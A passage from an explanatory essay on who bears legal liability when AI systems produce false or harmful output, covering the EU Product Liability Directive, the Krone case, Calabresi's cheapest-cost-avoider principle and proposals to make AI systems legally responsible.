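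In all these cases, nobody reviewed the AI output before it reached readers. If the water official published a false, AI-written accusation against a plumbing company, the obvious party for the company to sue would be her department, which chose to publish it. The department could try to recover its costs from the developer, but terms of use like OpenAI's would probably make that difficult.

### What the EU's product liability rules cover

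Walters lost partly because he couldn't show carelessness. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

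Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. Parltrack's *Liability for defective products* sets out the exclusions, which also cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If an AI system is defective, the rules would probably work as follows:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or medically recognised harm to someone's mental health | Yes |
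| Faulty AI-written control software floods a family's home | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes a company's customer records | No |
| Faulty software wrecks a machine used only for business | No |
| A false statement damages someone's reputation | No |
| A customer overpays after bad advice from a chatbot | No |

The directive would therefore not have helped Walters or Moffatt, and it wouldn't help Starbuck with damage to his reputation.

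It is less clear whether the directive covers physical harm from a faulty text. Suppose a resident stops filtering her water because of the false briefing, and her child gets lead poisoning. The directive covers that kind of injury, but the briefing is information, which may not count as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the old directive, and the new directive's introductory text likewise excludes the content of digital files such as e-books.

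The resident could instead argue that the language model is the defective product. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the Commission's original proposal, which treats software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. She would say that a model that invents safety information does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. The developer would reply that the model's output is still only information, that it warned users about errors, and that the official should have checked the figure before publishing it.

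Her argument would be stronger if a chatbot had advised her directly, because no official would stand between the model and the injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports an American lawsuit in which a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. Under the new directive, a European court would have to decide whether such an answer is part of how the product behaves or only information, like the horseradish column.

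### Who could have prevented the error most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. One way to do that is to make whoever could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. That person or company then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

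If a model cites a report that doesn't exist, the signer is usually the cheapest cost avoider, meaning the party who can prevent the mistake most easily. She can look the report up in a minute and knows that she is about to rely on it. The developer can make invented sources rarer for everyone, but it can't tell which of millions of citations somebody will publish. A developer that sells a legal research tool and already has a database of cases is in a different position, because it could have the software look up every citation before a lawyer sees it, at almost no cost.

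Responsibility for a hidden defect that affects every user belongs with the developer. Suppose a drafting tool drops everything after page 100 of an uploaded document without warning. If each of 20,000 customers needs three hours of testing to discover this, they will spend 60,000 hours in total. The developer's engineers might find and fix it in 200. Once the developer has warned its customers, however, an employer that keeps uploading 150-page documents can avoid the problem more easily than the developer can.

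Only the employer can fix an impossible quota. At the insurance company, two more reviewers at $40 an hour would cost $640 a day. If they reduced the number of bad letters from five a day to two, and each bad letter caused $300 of harm, they would prevent $900 of harm a day and would be worth hiring. If each bad letter caused only $100 of harm, they would prevent just $300 a day, and the company would do better to compensate the customers. In that case, it should stop presenting the employee's approval as evidence that somebody checked the letter.

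Responsibility for an error can depend on the workload. Looking up a source takes a minute, so someone signing one letter can easily catch an invented source. But if that person has 200 letters to sign and each cites five sources, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours, and the employer becomes responsible for an invented source that gets through.

Calabresi's principle can be hard to apply because courts often don't know what a precaution would have cost, and the developer may be the only party with good figures. The principle also doesn't settle who deserves blame, since a developer might be best placed to fix a defect that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. And holding someone liable has little effect if she can't pay. A reviewer with $5,000 in savings cannot compensate a child for a $2 million injury, which is another reason to let the family sue the reviewer's employer.

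### Could the AI system itself be responsible?

Air Canada gave no reasons for treating its chatbot as separate from the company, but others have made a serious case for holding AI systems responsible. A model produced the figure of 4,200 pipes, and neither its developer nor the official knew that it would. A model can also revise its work in response to criticism, which is part of what people expect from a responsible author. A defendant doesn't have to be human under the law, since companies can already own property, sign contracts and pay damages. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. A victim could then claim against one defendant without working out which engineer, employer or user was at fault.

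The first difficulty is that an AI system owns nothing. Tate and Yang note that the law treats AI tools as property, which cannot have duties. Lawmakers could require a fund for each system, but its developer or users would have to pay for it. If victims could claim only from the fund, a developer could put in $1 million and avoid paying the rest of a $20 million loss. Compulsory insurance for developers would give victims one place to claim without that loophole.

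Another objection to holding an AI system responsible is that sanctions don't affect it as they affect a company. A fine can change a company's behaviour because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. A language model loses nothing when somebody pays a fine in its name. Its developer can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, which might prevent the next error, but then the developer is the one responding to the penalty. This objection would be weaker if a future system had interests that a sanction could harm, but people would then have to ask whether the system deserved that harm.

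An AI system also can't answer for its work as a person or company can. If someone asks a year later where the 4,200 came from, the model may have no record of the conversation, and its explanation may have nothing to do with how the number arose. A newer model may have replaced it by then.

A company can answer for harm, even though it can explain itself only through people, because it keeps files and money from one year to the next and appoints people with the authority to withdraw a statement. An AI system has these things only if a person or organisation provides them, and that provider is in a better position to answer for the harm. Recording which model wrote a draft is still useful because, if 300 water departments report the same invented figure, the developer can look for a common cause.
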